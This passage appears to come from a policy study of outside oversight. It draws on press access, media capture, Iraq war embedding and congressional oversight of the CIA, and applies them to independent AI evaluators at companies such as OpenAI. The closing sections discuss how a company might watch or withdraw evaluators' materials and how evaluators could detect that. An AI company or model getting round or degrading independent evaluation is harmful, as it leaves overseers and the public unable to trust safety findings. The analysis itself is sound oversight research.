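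One weakness is that Bennett measured opposition in Congress by what the Times reported of it. Both figures could have fallen because the paper's reporters lost interest in members who were still objecting. The study also covers only one newspaper and one issue, and Bennett presents it as a first test.

Journalists can engage in indexing without being afraid, or even knowing that they are doing it. Bennett once complained to Tom Brokaw, the NBC news anchor, that the networks had stopped covering El Salvador when Congress stopped arguing about it. Brokaw asked what the media were supposed to do once the debate in Congress had ended.

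### The price of silencing every outlet

A government that wants to suppress a story has to silence every outlet that could publish it. Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand*, worked out what this would cost. In their model, *n* news outlets all have proof that the government is bad. An outlet that publishes the story alone earns *a* from its audience, and outlets that publish together share that amount. The government gains *r* from staying in office. It can buy silence with money or favours, such as helpful regulation, but giving an outlet a benefit worth 1 costs the government *τ*.

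It might seem that each outlet would settle for its share of the story, a/n, so that the total bill would be the same however many outlets there were. But an outlet that expects all the others to stay silent knows it could have the whole audience to itself. The government therefore has to pay each one as if it were the only outlet with the story. Silencing them all is worthwhile only if

n × τ × a ≤ r.

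Suppose the story is worth 10 to each outlet, each favour costs the government twice what it is worth to the outlet, and staying in office is worth 100 to the government. Silencing each outlet then costs the government 20, so it can justify silencing five outlets but not six. If there are six, it has no reason to do favours for any of them, because one published report is enough to inform the voters.

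Besley and Prat get a similar result when the government offers interviews instead of favours. An interview with the president is worth less to an outlet if its rivals get one too. If the interviews are worth 30 in total, two outlets get 15 each, so each does better by keeping quiet about a story worth 10. Four outlets get only 7.5 each, so any of them would gain by publishing.

The protection depends on how many outlets have the evidence. In another version of the model, some outlets spend more on reporting and find out more. The government only has to silence the ones that found the story, so a hundred newspapers offer little protection if only two have the proof.

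Besley and Prat also compared 88 countries. National leaders had been in office for an average of 12.4 years where the state owned a large part of the newspaper market, and 5.2 years elsewhere. This fits the model but does not confirm it, because leaders who stay in power longer also have more time to take over newspapers.

### Living with the troops in Iraq

During the 1991 Gulf War, the US military mostly kept reporters in supervised groups, which greatly annoyed them. In 2003, however, the Department of Defense promised "long-term, minimally restrictive access" to US forces in its *Public Affairs Guidance (PAG) on Embedding Media During Possible Future Operations/Deployments* (2003). About 600 journalists travelled with military units during the invasion of Iraq, sharing the troops' food and sleeping quarters.

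Embedded reporters first had to sign a set of ground rules. Anyone who broke them could be removed immediately from the unit and the region, according to the text reprinted in The News Media & The Law's *Ground rules outline dos and don’ts for embeds* (2003). The same passage says the rules were not meant to stop reporters from publishing embarrassing or negative information. According to The Digital Journalist's *Putting the Media in Soldiers Shoes*, the restrictions covered classified material, operations and locations that could give away troop movements, and pictures that identified prisoners.

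Accounts differ on whether officers could read articles before publication. In Contexts' *Controlling the Media in Iraq*, the sociologist Andrew Lindner writes that reporters agreed to let military officials review their work. ENR's *Defense Dept. Establishes Ground Rules for Reporters Covering U.S. Forces* says the military promised not to review articles in general, but its press officers could check an article if they had given the reporter special access. Press officers were also told to ask why they should not release information, rather than why they should, and soldiers, not reporters, were responsible for keeping secrets.

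Pentagon officials said they wanted independent witnesses because they expected Saddam Hussein's government to lie about the war. They also wanted Americans to see how well trained US troops were. Critics called the programme part of a White House campaign to sell the war. These explanations are compatible, since the Pentagon could have expected honest reporting to build support for the war.

The reporters depended on their units for transport and protection, and they could not move to another unit if the story was elsewhere. In a report on the programme, the Institute for Defense Analyses proposed revising this "embed-for-life" policy and reviewing the ground rules. George Wilson, who was embedded for National Journal, compared himself to the second dog in a sled team. He could see the dog in front and whatever passed on either side, but he could not leave the team to look more closely.

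### What the embedded reporters wrote

*Embedding Journalists in Military Combat Units* (Pfau, Haigh and colleagues, 2004) analysed 291 articles from four large US newspapers. The articles covered the first five days of the Iraq invasion, the war in Afghanistan in 2001 and the ground war against Iraq in 1991. Coders scored how favourable each article was to the military, how trustworthy it made the troops seem, and how much it focused on individual events and people instead of the wider war.

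| Average score | Embedded reporters | Other reporters |
|---|---|---|
| Tone towards the military (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 3.42 |
| Trustworthiness of troops (1 to 5) | 4.66 | 3.92 |
| Focus on individual events (1 to 5) | 4.56 | 2.82 |

The midpoint of the tone scale is 4, so embedded reporters' articles were slightly favourable on average and the others slightly unfavourable. The difference is considerable, about as large as the usual variation between articles. But coverage of the 2003 invasion as a whole was not significantly more favourable than coverage of the two earlier wars, despite the scale of the programme.

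The coders were public affairs staff from the Department of Defense studying at the researchers' university. Pfau and colleagues acknowledge that this could have biased the scores, but argue that it would have affected both groups of articles equally. The effect may not have been equal, because the coders learned from the articles which reporters were embedded, and their employer had a stake in the programme.

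A 2005 television study by Sean Aday and colleagues found a smaller difference. According to Contexts, only 9 per cent of embedded reporters took a supportive tone, compared with 5.6 per cent of those working independently.

Lindner looked at what the articles covered instead of their tone. He and two assistants sampled 742 articles by 156 English-language print reporters from the first six weeks of the war. At least 2,100 civilians died in those weeks, but only 12 per cent of articles by embedded reporters mentioned civilian deaths, compared with 30 per cent of articles by independent reporters who could travel freely and half of articles by reporters based in Baghdad. Embedded reporters used a soldier as a source in 93 per cent of their articles, more than twice as often as independent reporters.

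About half of the embedded reporters' articles described combat or military movements, so their coverage went beyond cheerful stories about the troops. They also wrote 71 per cent of the sampled front-page articles, so their view of the war reached the most readers.

### Sympathy or a narrow view

These differences have two main explanations. Embedded reporters may have gone easy on the soldiers because they liked them, relied on them for protection or feared being sent home. Or they may have reported honestly on what they saw, which was mostly soldiers.

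Pfau and colleagues favour sympathy as the explanation for the tone of embedded reporters' coverage. They cite research on how people bond under danger, and quote an embedded correspondent who said that reporters "absolutely" wanted their unit to succeed. Their figures on tone fit this explanation, but a difference in subject matter could produce almost the same figures.

Suppose that every reporter, embedded or not, writes about soldiers with an average tone of 4.5 and about everything else with an average tone of 2.5. Embedded reporters write about soldiers in 90 per cent of their articles and the others in 45 per cent. The average scores are then

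embedded: 0.90 × 4.5 + 0.10 × 2.5 = 4.3

others: 0.45 × 4.5 + 0.55 × 2.5 = 3.4.

These inputs are invented, but the results almost match the real scores without any reporter having softened a word.

Lindner prefers this second explanation. According to Penn State's *Embedded reporting influences war coverage, study shows*, he suggested that the issue may be whom reporters could talk to rather than their objectivity. His best evidence comes from reporters in Baghdad, who said much more about civilians and less about soldiers because they also had a narrow view, but of the other side of the war. Independent reporters, who could move around, covered combat nearly as often as embedded ones and used Iraqi sources in almost three-quarters of their articles.

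This does not rule out sympathy, since an embedded reporter who saw a dead civilian might have left the death out to protect the unit. News organisations also decided whom to send where, and may have told their embedded staff to concentrate on the troops. A better test would compare articles by embedded and independent reporters who saw the same event. None of these studies did that, and none measured how often the military removed a reporter or threatened to.

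The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More independent-minded reporters might reduce the effect of sympathy, but they would still miss what happened a few miles from their unit, which only reporters in other places could cover.

### The Associated Press and the Gulf of Mexico

In February 2025 the White House began excluding the Associated Press (AP) from the Oval Office, Air Force One and other places with room for only a few reporters. President Trump had renamed the Gulf of Mexico the Gulf of America, and the AP kept using the old name while acknowledging the new one.

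The White House openly gave this as its reason, so the exclusion was much more clearly a punishment than OpenAI's three-year refusal to talk to Karen Hao, which the company never explained. The government argued that the AP was free to publish what it liked, but that a right to report does not include a right to enter the president's office.

The AP sued, and on 8 April Judge Trevor McFadden ruled in its favor. He held that the government did not have to admit any reporters to these places, but that if it admitted some, it could not exclude others for their viewpoint. On 6 June an appeals panel voted two to one to suspend most of his order while the case continued. The majority thought the president was probably entitled to choose reporters by viewpoint in places such as the Oval Office. It left the order in force for the East Room, where the White House holds larger events. In July the full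 appeals court declined to intervene.

### The Pentagon's rules on asking questions

The Pentagon changed its own terms that autumn. To keep their passes, reporters had to sign a form acknowledging that the department could treat them as a security risk if they solicited unauthorised information from its staff, even if it was not classified. An early version also suggested that officials must approve information before its release, but the revised rules said reporters did not have to submit their articles for approval.

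Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said access to the Pentagon was a privilege, and the department described the rules as a sensible way to prevent leaks that could endanger troops. It said reporters only had to confirm that they understood the policy, not that they agreed with it. The military does have secrets that could get people killed if they leaked, and reporters in Iraq had accepted strict limits on what they could reveal.

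But the 2003 rules had mainly let soldiers decide what they could safely say, while under the new ones the Pentagon could penalise a reporter for asking. Almost every major news organisation refused to sign, including The New York Times, The Washington Post, Reuters, the AP and the main television networks. Fox News and Newsmax, which are generally friendly to Trump, also refused. One America News was among the few that signed. In October 2025 dozens of reporters handed in their passes, and the Pentagon soon announced a new press corps made up largely of conservative outlets.

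The New York Times sued in December. On 20 March 2026, Judge Paul Friedman ruled that central parts of the policy were unconstitutional. He found that the rules did not tell reporters clearly enough which ordinary journalistic work could make them lose their passes, and that the rules discriminated by viewpoint. He ordered the department to restore the passes of the newspaper's reporters. The Pentagon said it would appeal. It also closed the reporters' work area in the building and announced that reporters would need escorts.

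That response shows how hard it is for a court to restore access in practice. A judge can return a pass to a reporter, but passes were most useful for letting reporters run into officers in the corridors, and an escort can prevent that.

### How far evaluators resemble reporters

Evaluators embedded at AI companies, like embedded reporters, can go only where their host allows, and they may want to be invited back. The Iraq studies suggest that limited access may distort their reports at least as much as friendship with the staff does. An evaluator at OpenAI could be fair about the models and staff it was allowed to examine and still miss a serious problem in a model outside its assignment.

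Indexing may also affect what the public hears about AI. If reporters take their cue from disagreement among insiders, a company whose staff stop arguing in public will face fewer awkward questions, even if its models are no safer. This is a guess based on Bennett's research on political news, which did not cover companies.

The comparison is weaker on numbers, because hundreds of news organisations can report on the Pentagon but only a handful of evaluators can test the most advanced models. Under Besley and Prat's model, even that handful offers less protection than it seems to, because OpenAI gave its four evaluators different assignments. If only Apollo sees the evidence of a particular fault, OpenAI would need to silence only Apollo to suppress it. Giving two evaluators the same evidence would make a finding harder to suppress, though it would cost more and leave other areas unexamined.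 The model fits evaluators imperfectly, because a non-profit earns no advertising revenue from a scoop, though it may gain donations and a reputation for honesty.

The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech and the press, restricts the government but not private companies. So the AP could ask a judge whether the White House had excluded it for its viewpoint. An evaluator that lost its access after a harsh report would generally have no such constitutional claim against OpenAI or Anthropic, and would need a contract or a specific law to protect it.

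Reporters can also refuse bad terms and keep reporting. Those who gave up their Pentagon passes could still phone their sources, talk to members of Congress and read leaked documents. Evaluators who refused a company's terms could still test its public products and interview former staff, but they could not test an unreleased model. If all of them refused, as most of the Pentagon press corps did, the company would lose some credibility, but the public would have no independent tests of that model before its release.

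## Intelligence agencies and their overseers: the Iraq estimate and the CIA interrogation study

When US intelligence agencies refuse to share information, the members of Congress who oversee them have fewer other ways to get it than Pentagon reporters do, because most of what they need is secret and the agencies hold it. In October 2002 the CIA gave the public a more confident account of Iraq's weapons than the secret one Congress had received three days earlier. Between 2009 and 2014 a Senate committee studied the CIA's interrogation of prisoners, using a computer network that the CIA maintained. The agency removed documents from the network and searched the committee's files.

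### Why few people sound the alarm

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways for Congress to watch government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems itself. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare list reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings as examples, all of which take resources. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules that help citizens and interest groups monitor an agency and complain when it misbehaves. Congress may therefore seem idle when it is relying on others to report problems.

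Fire alarms work badly when few people can see the fire. Suppose that everyone who notices an agency breaking a rule has a 10 per cent chance of complaining to Congress. If *n* people notice, the chance of at least one complaint is

1 − 0.9ⁿ.

Congress is less likely to hear about wrongdoing when few people know of it. In an invented example, an agriculture department wrongs 20 farmers, and each has a 10 per cent chance of complaining to Congress. The chance that Congress hears from at least one is 88 per cent. If only two officials know about a secret programme and each is as likely to complain as a farmer, the chance is 19 per cent. Those officials also risk their careers by talking to the wrong person. If that lowers each one's chance of complaining to 2 per cent, Congress has only a 4 per cent chance of finding out. The political scientist Amy Zegart described the same difficulty to Good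 Authority. In other fields, think tanks and interest groups fill gaps in what Congress knows, but on intelligence "Congress is on its own".

That leaves police patrols, and Zegart argues in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* that Congress does these poorly. Only two of the 535 members of the Congress elected in 2008 had worked for an intelligence agency. A former chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee said that learning the basics usually took half of a member's eight-year term on the committee. The Senate dropped its limit on committee terms in 2005, but the House kept its own. Supporters say the limits stop members from growing too close to the agencies. Zegart replies that Congress doesn't apply this logic to the armed services committees, and suspects that members mainly want to move on to committees that help them win votes.

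Members of Congress have little to gain from overseeing intelligence agencies, because voters rarely care about it and members can't discuss it with them. They must read classified documents in a secure room, and one staffer estimated that fewer than half of members did so. In 2005 the House Intelligence Committee held 23 hearings, counting secret ones, while the Foreign Affairs Committee held 104. Zegart acknowledges that such counts miss informal phone calls, as well as plans that an agency drops because it fears a hearing.

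Congress has also weakened its main threat, cutting an agency's money, by leaving the decision to the appropriations committees. The intelligence committees can only recommend cuts. The Senate Intelligence Committee voted twice to end a secret satellite programme whose cost had reportedly grown from $5 billion to $9.5 billion, but the appropriators kept funding it.

Zegart doubts that full disclosure by the agencies would improve oversight much on its own, because what members learn from briefings depends on the questions they ask. Similarly, the academics who worked with Meta did not ask for some data because they did not know they could use it.

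### Two versions of the Iraq estimate

A National Intelligence Estimate is the US intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint judgement on a subject. As Congress prepared to vote on war, senators asked for one on Iraq's weapons. The CIA delivered it on the evening of 1 October 2002. On 4 October, the CIA released a public white paper because members of Congress wanted a document they could cite in debate, according to Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *Bush Speech Overstated Iraq Report; al-Qaida Link Wasn't Definite*.

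The White House declassified parts of the estimate in July 2003, after the invasion. Readers could then compare them with the white paper, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). The table draws on the declassified text in the Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* and the comparison in the Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004).

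| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | "We judge Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents" | "Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents" |
| Chemical stockpile | "Little specific information"; probably at least 100 tonnes, possibly 500 | "Probably" a few hundred tonnes; no mention of how little the agencies knew |
| Purpose of Iraq's drones | Probably biological attack; Air Force intelligence disagreed | "Most analysts" believed it was probably biological attack |
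| Nuclear programme | State Department's intelligence bureau found the evidence inadequate | "Most analysts" thought Iraq was rebuilding it |
| Attacks on the United States | Iraq was holding back for now; low confidence about what it might do | Judgement and confidence level both missing |

The phrase "most analysts" was accurate but hid the fact that the dissenters included specialists on two of the most technical questions. The Air Force had main responsibility for analysing drone technology, and its intelligence director thought Iraq's new drone was probably for reconnaissance. Experts at the Department of Energy thought the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were poorly suited to enriching uranium, though their department agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Carnegie Endowment found that the CIA named none of the dissenting agencies in the white paper and explained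 the minority's reasoning only once.

The CIA also changed how it described what it didn't know. In the classified estimate, the agencies blamed Iraqi deception for hiding part of the weapons programmes, then added, "We lack specific information on many key aspects". In the closest sentence in its white paper, the CIA attributed the missing information entirely to Iraq's "vigorous concealment efforts", so readers could easily take the gap in the evidence as a sign of guilt.

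One change added the words "potentially against the US Homeland" to a sentence about how Iraq could deliver biological weapons. Senate investigators asked the CIA's director, George Tenet, and the official who oversaw the estimate about the change. A committee aide said that neither knew who had made it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*.

Senator Jay Rockefeller, the committee's vice chairman, overstated the pattern when he said that the changes "broke all in one direction", towards greater danger. The CIA also made the threat seem smaller by leaving out the claims that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological agents and that it had added much of its chemical stockpile in the past year. Some of these cuts may have protected sources. But they mostly removed supporting detail, whereas the cuts that made the threat seem larger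 left readers without a way to judge how reliable the whole document was.

Officials told the committee that they had deleted phrases such as "we judge" for "purely" stylistic reasons, because the white paper was supposed to represent the whole government. This might explain the missing "we", though an editor could easily have written "US agencies judge" instead. The stylistic reasons do not explain the missing confidence levels. A better explanation is that some differences may come from an older draft. Officials had begun drafting the white paper in May 2002, months before Congress requested the estimate, and later merged the two in a hurry.

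At least one omission became public before Congress voted. According to *Bush / CIA / Iraq* (Stearns, 2002), the public knew by 9 October of the CIA's view that Iraq appeared to be avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States. Members of Congress could also read the classified estimate in a secure room, but the public did not learn of the dissents until after the invasion.

### Pressure, hints and choosing what to publish

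Politicisation means manipulating intelligence to suit a policy. In FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011), the political scientist Joshua Rovner describes two kinds. In direct politicisation, officials bully analysts into changing their findings. In the indirect kind, officials can signal which answer they want, and analysts can guess what they will gain or lose by supplying it.

Rovner believes that indirect pressure affected the work on Iraq from mid-2002. Officials asked analysts the same questions repeatedly, and some analysts suspected that the officials wanted a different answer. Such pressure is hard to prove because good oversight also involves repeated questions. A minister who thinks an analysis is sloppy should ask for a better one. Repeated questions are more suspicious if they stop as soon as the analyst gives the alarming answer.

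Governments can also mislead the public without influencing any analyst, by choosing what to publish. The British government released its own dossier in September 2002. A communications official suggested issuing it in the name of the Joint Intelligence Committee, the body that assesses intelligence for ministers, to make it "more interesting to the media". The prime minister, Tony Blair, told readers that the government could not publish everything it knew without endangering its sources. That was a legitimate reason for secrecy, but it led readers to assume that the unpublished evidence was stronger than what they had seen. According to FPRI, the unpublished evidence was limited and unreliable.

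An AI company can create the same impression by citing internal tests that it can't publish. Outsiders can't know whether those tests are more convincing than the ones they can see.

Publishing a confident claim also makes it harder to correct. UN inspectors returned to Iraq before the war and reported no sign of a revived weapons programme, but neither American nor British agencies seriously reconsidered. Rovner argues that this was because they would have had to admit publicly that they were wrong.

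### Could the analysts have made the mistake alone?

The agencies' defenders object that the analysts were already wrong without any pressure. Tenet (2003) stood by the estimate and said that its judgements were consistent with many years of earlier work. The classified version included caveats but still expressed "high confidence" that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, which it did not have. According to *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004), the Senate committee found in 2004 that the main judgements were overstated or lacked support in the underlying reports. The committee also reported finding no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their judgements on Iraq's weapons.

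There is a plausible innocent explanation. Iraq had hidden weapons before, and the inspectors had left in 1998. Rovner (2015) notes in *Why U.S. intelligence is right about Iran* that analysts had very little reliable information. Experts who had once missed a secret programme may have been determined not to miss another.

But the judgements were less consistent than Tenet claimed. The 2002 estimate raised the upper limit on Iraq's chemical stockpile from 100 tonnes to 500. Rovner writes that the analysts had no new information and based the figure on the size of Iraq's stockpile before the 1991 Gulf War. The analysts also stated definitively for the first time that Iraq had biological weapons. These changes came as the White House was making its case for war, which is consistent with indirect pressure on the analysts. But they also came a year after the September 2001 attacks, which had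 made many people more inclined to assume the worst.

The evidence on the white paper is clearer. The CIA had the classified estimate when it published the paper, so bad sources and mistaken analysis cannot explain why the public version was worded with more certainty than the secret one. Even if analysts were wrong about Iraq without any pressure, the CIA misrepresented how sure they were.

According to the National Security Archive, the Senate committee withheld parts of its 2004 report from the CIA until publication so that nobody could scoop or spin them. These were the sections on the white paper and on Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the UN. Because the CIA had no time to declassify them, readers at first saw long blacked-out passages. Companies that review AI evaluators' drafts, by contrast, get advance notice of the findings.

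### A Senate investigation on the CIA's network

The CIA began detaining and interrogating terrorism suspects in 2002. For four years it briefed only the chairman and vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee about the programme. The other members learned of it in September 2006, hours before President Bush announced it. In December 2007 they read in the New York Times that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. The agency's director assured them that written cables were an adequate record. Two committee staffers spent many months reading the cables and found that the interrogations had been much harsher than the CIA had told the committee.

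In March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 for a full study. Its chair, Dianne Feinstein, described what happened next in a Senate speech, *CIA Detention and Interrogation Report* (2014). Feinstein was a party to the dispute, but she cited written agreements and dates that the CIA could have challenged.

The committee wanted the CIA to send the documents to the committee's offices, as agencies had done in earlier investigations. The CIA insisted that committee staff read them in a building it leased in Virginia. In return, it agreed to provide a separate computer network. Within the CIA, only technicians could enter the network, and they needed the committee's permission to share anything on it with colleagues.

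The CIA hired contractors to read every page several times before the committee's staff could see it. The agency wanted to catch irrelevant documents and any that the president might have a legal right to withhold. Feinstein called this unnecessary, slow and very expensive, and pointed out that the contractors would not otherwise have had access to such sensitive documents. The committee eventually received 6.2 million pages, without an index. Its staff asked for a search tool and began to copy or print important documents.

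In May 2010 the staff noticed that some documents had disappeared. According to Feinstein, CIA personnel first denied removing them, then blamed the contractors, then said the White House had ordered the removal, which the White House denied. The CIA had withdrawn about 870 documents or pages in February and about 50 more in May. It apologised and promised not to remove documents again.

By then, or soon afterwards, the staff had found drafts of an internal CIA study known as the Panetta review, after the director at the time. The Panetta review acknowledged serious wrongdoing by the agency. Most of these drafts later disappeared from the network too. The committee did not know who had made the drafts available, or whether the CIA had meant to.

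### The search of the committee's files

The committee approved its 6,300-page study in December 2012. In its June 2013 reply, the CIA accepted that it had managed parts of the programme badly, but rejected the committee's findings that it had systematically misled others and that harsh interrogation had produced no unique intelligence. It also complained that the committee had interviewed none of the officers involved. The committee answered that a criminal investigation had made interviews impractical and that it had used records of earlier interviews. Interviewing the officers might have explained why they wrote what they did at the time.

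Feinstein said the CIA's reply contradicted its own Panetta review on important points. Her staff therefore took a printed part of the review to the committee's Senate offices. The 2009 agreement required the CIA to check documents before they left the building. The staff took the pages without that check, though Feinstein said they had blacked out the names and locations the CIA would have removed.

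On 15 January 2014 the CIA's director, John Brennan, told Feinstein that his staff had searched the committee's side of the network, including its internal work and messages. The CIA said it wanted to know how the committee had got the review, according to ABA Journal's *Feinstein*. An agency has good reason to investigate a possible leak of classified documents, but the CIA could have asked the committee first, and Feinstein said it never did. *Wyden Statement on CIA Search of Computers Used by Senate Intelligence Committee* (2014) adds that the CIA had recently told a court that the work on those computers belonged to the committee.

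The CIA's acting general counsel then reported the committee's staff to the Justice Department for possible crimes. He had been chief lawyer of the unit that ran the interrogation programme, and the committee had named him more than 1,600 times in its study. Feinstein called the referral a potential attempt to intimidate her staff. Whatever his motive, he should have left the decision to refer them to someone whose conduct the committee was not investigating.

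Brennan said publicly in March that people alleging "spying and monitoring and hacking" would "be proved wrong", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Dianne Feinstein Warns CIA Behavior Directly Challenges Constitution*. In July the CIA's own inspector general found that five employees had improperly gained or arranged access to the committee's files, and that the report to the Justice Department was based on inaccurate information. Brennan apologised to the committee's leaders. The Justice Department declined to pursue either side, and a review board that Brennan appointed later recommended against punishing the five, partly because the rules for the shared network had been unclear.

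The findings of the CIA's own inspector general support Feinstein's main complaint. The board was partly right about the rules, which the two sides had set out in an exchange of letters. But the agreement Feinstein quoted clearly barred the CIA's technicians from passing the committee's information to colleagues without permission.

### Redacting the public summary

The committee sought to publish only a summary of about 500 pages, and the executive branch had to declassify it first. The White House let the CIA lead this work, so the agency initially chose which criticisms of itself to black out. When the summary came back in August 2014, the director of national intelligence said that more than 85 per cent of the text was visible. Feinstein objected that the cuts hid facts supporting the committee's conclusions.

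The percentage was a poor measure of the damage. In one dispute, the CIA wanted to remove even the false names that the committee had given CIA officers, because a reader could combine them with other details to identify someone. But without them, readers could not tell whether an officer had made one mistake or ten. After months of negotiation, the committee released the summary in December with fewer cuts, but without the false names.

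### Why governments tolerate some leaks

Committee members learned about the destroyed videotapes from a newspaper report that embarrassed the CIA. Anonymous sources later helped the agency by telling reporters that committee staff might have hacked it. Both disclosures concerned secret matters.

David Pozen, a law professor, explains in *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013) why the US government condemns leaks but seldom prosecutes leakers. Secrecy laws are broad and leaks are common, yet he counts only about a dozen prosecutions for leaking to the media in nearly a century. Leakers are hard to catch, but Pozen argues that officials also benefit from the leniency, because they sometimes give reporters secret information themselves to test an idea or win support without taking responsibility for it.

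These planted stories persuade people only if some leaks are real. Suppose ten anonymous stories appear, five planted by the government and five leaked against its wishes. If the government punished all five real leakers, everyone would know it had planted the other stories. By tolerating some real leaks, it keeps the two kinds hard to tell apart.

A company that gives reporters anonymous briefings might have the same incentive, but Pozen's argument concerns governments. Companies can also punish leakers more easily, because they can dismiss an employee without proving a crime. His theory suggests testing whether an organisation treats flattering and unflattering leaks alike. Outsiders can rarely do this, because they seldom know which flattering stories the organisation authorised.

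### Working inside the organisation under review

AI evaluators who work on company premises face some of the same risks as the Senate staff. When METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring in the summer of 2026, for example, they used OpenAI devices that had to stay in the building. A company that runs the evaluators' computers may be able to see what they search for and infer which problems they are close to finding. It may also be able to withdraw a document after they have read it. No public evidence shows that an AI company has done either.

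The Senate staff could prove that documents had disappeared partly because they knew the collection well and had copied what mattered. Companies usually forbid evaluators to take copies away, for good security reasons. An evaluator could instead keep a list of file names with a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The list would reveal little about the contents but would let the evaluator detect later changes. The company and the evaluator would also need to agree in their contract on who may enter the evaluator's workspace and what the company must do if it suspects a leak.

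The committee had much stronger powers than any AI evaluator. It could issue subpoenas, hold hearings and recommend budget cuts, and the CIA could not end its oversight by declining to renew a contract. Yet the committee agreed to use the CIA's building and network and to let the agency check documents. Forcing the CIA to hand over millions of secret pages could have meant a long fight with the White House, and the appropriations committees controlled the agency's funding. Senate rules also allowed the committee to seek a vote to publish over the president's objection, but it negotiated over redactions instead.

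The committee's powers mattered most when the arrangement broke down. Feinstein could describe the search on the Senate floor, where the Constitution protects members from lawsuits and prosecution over what they say. An evaluator that discovered a similar search of its files by an AI company would first have to check whether its confidentiality agreement allowed it to tell anyone.
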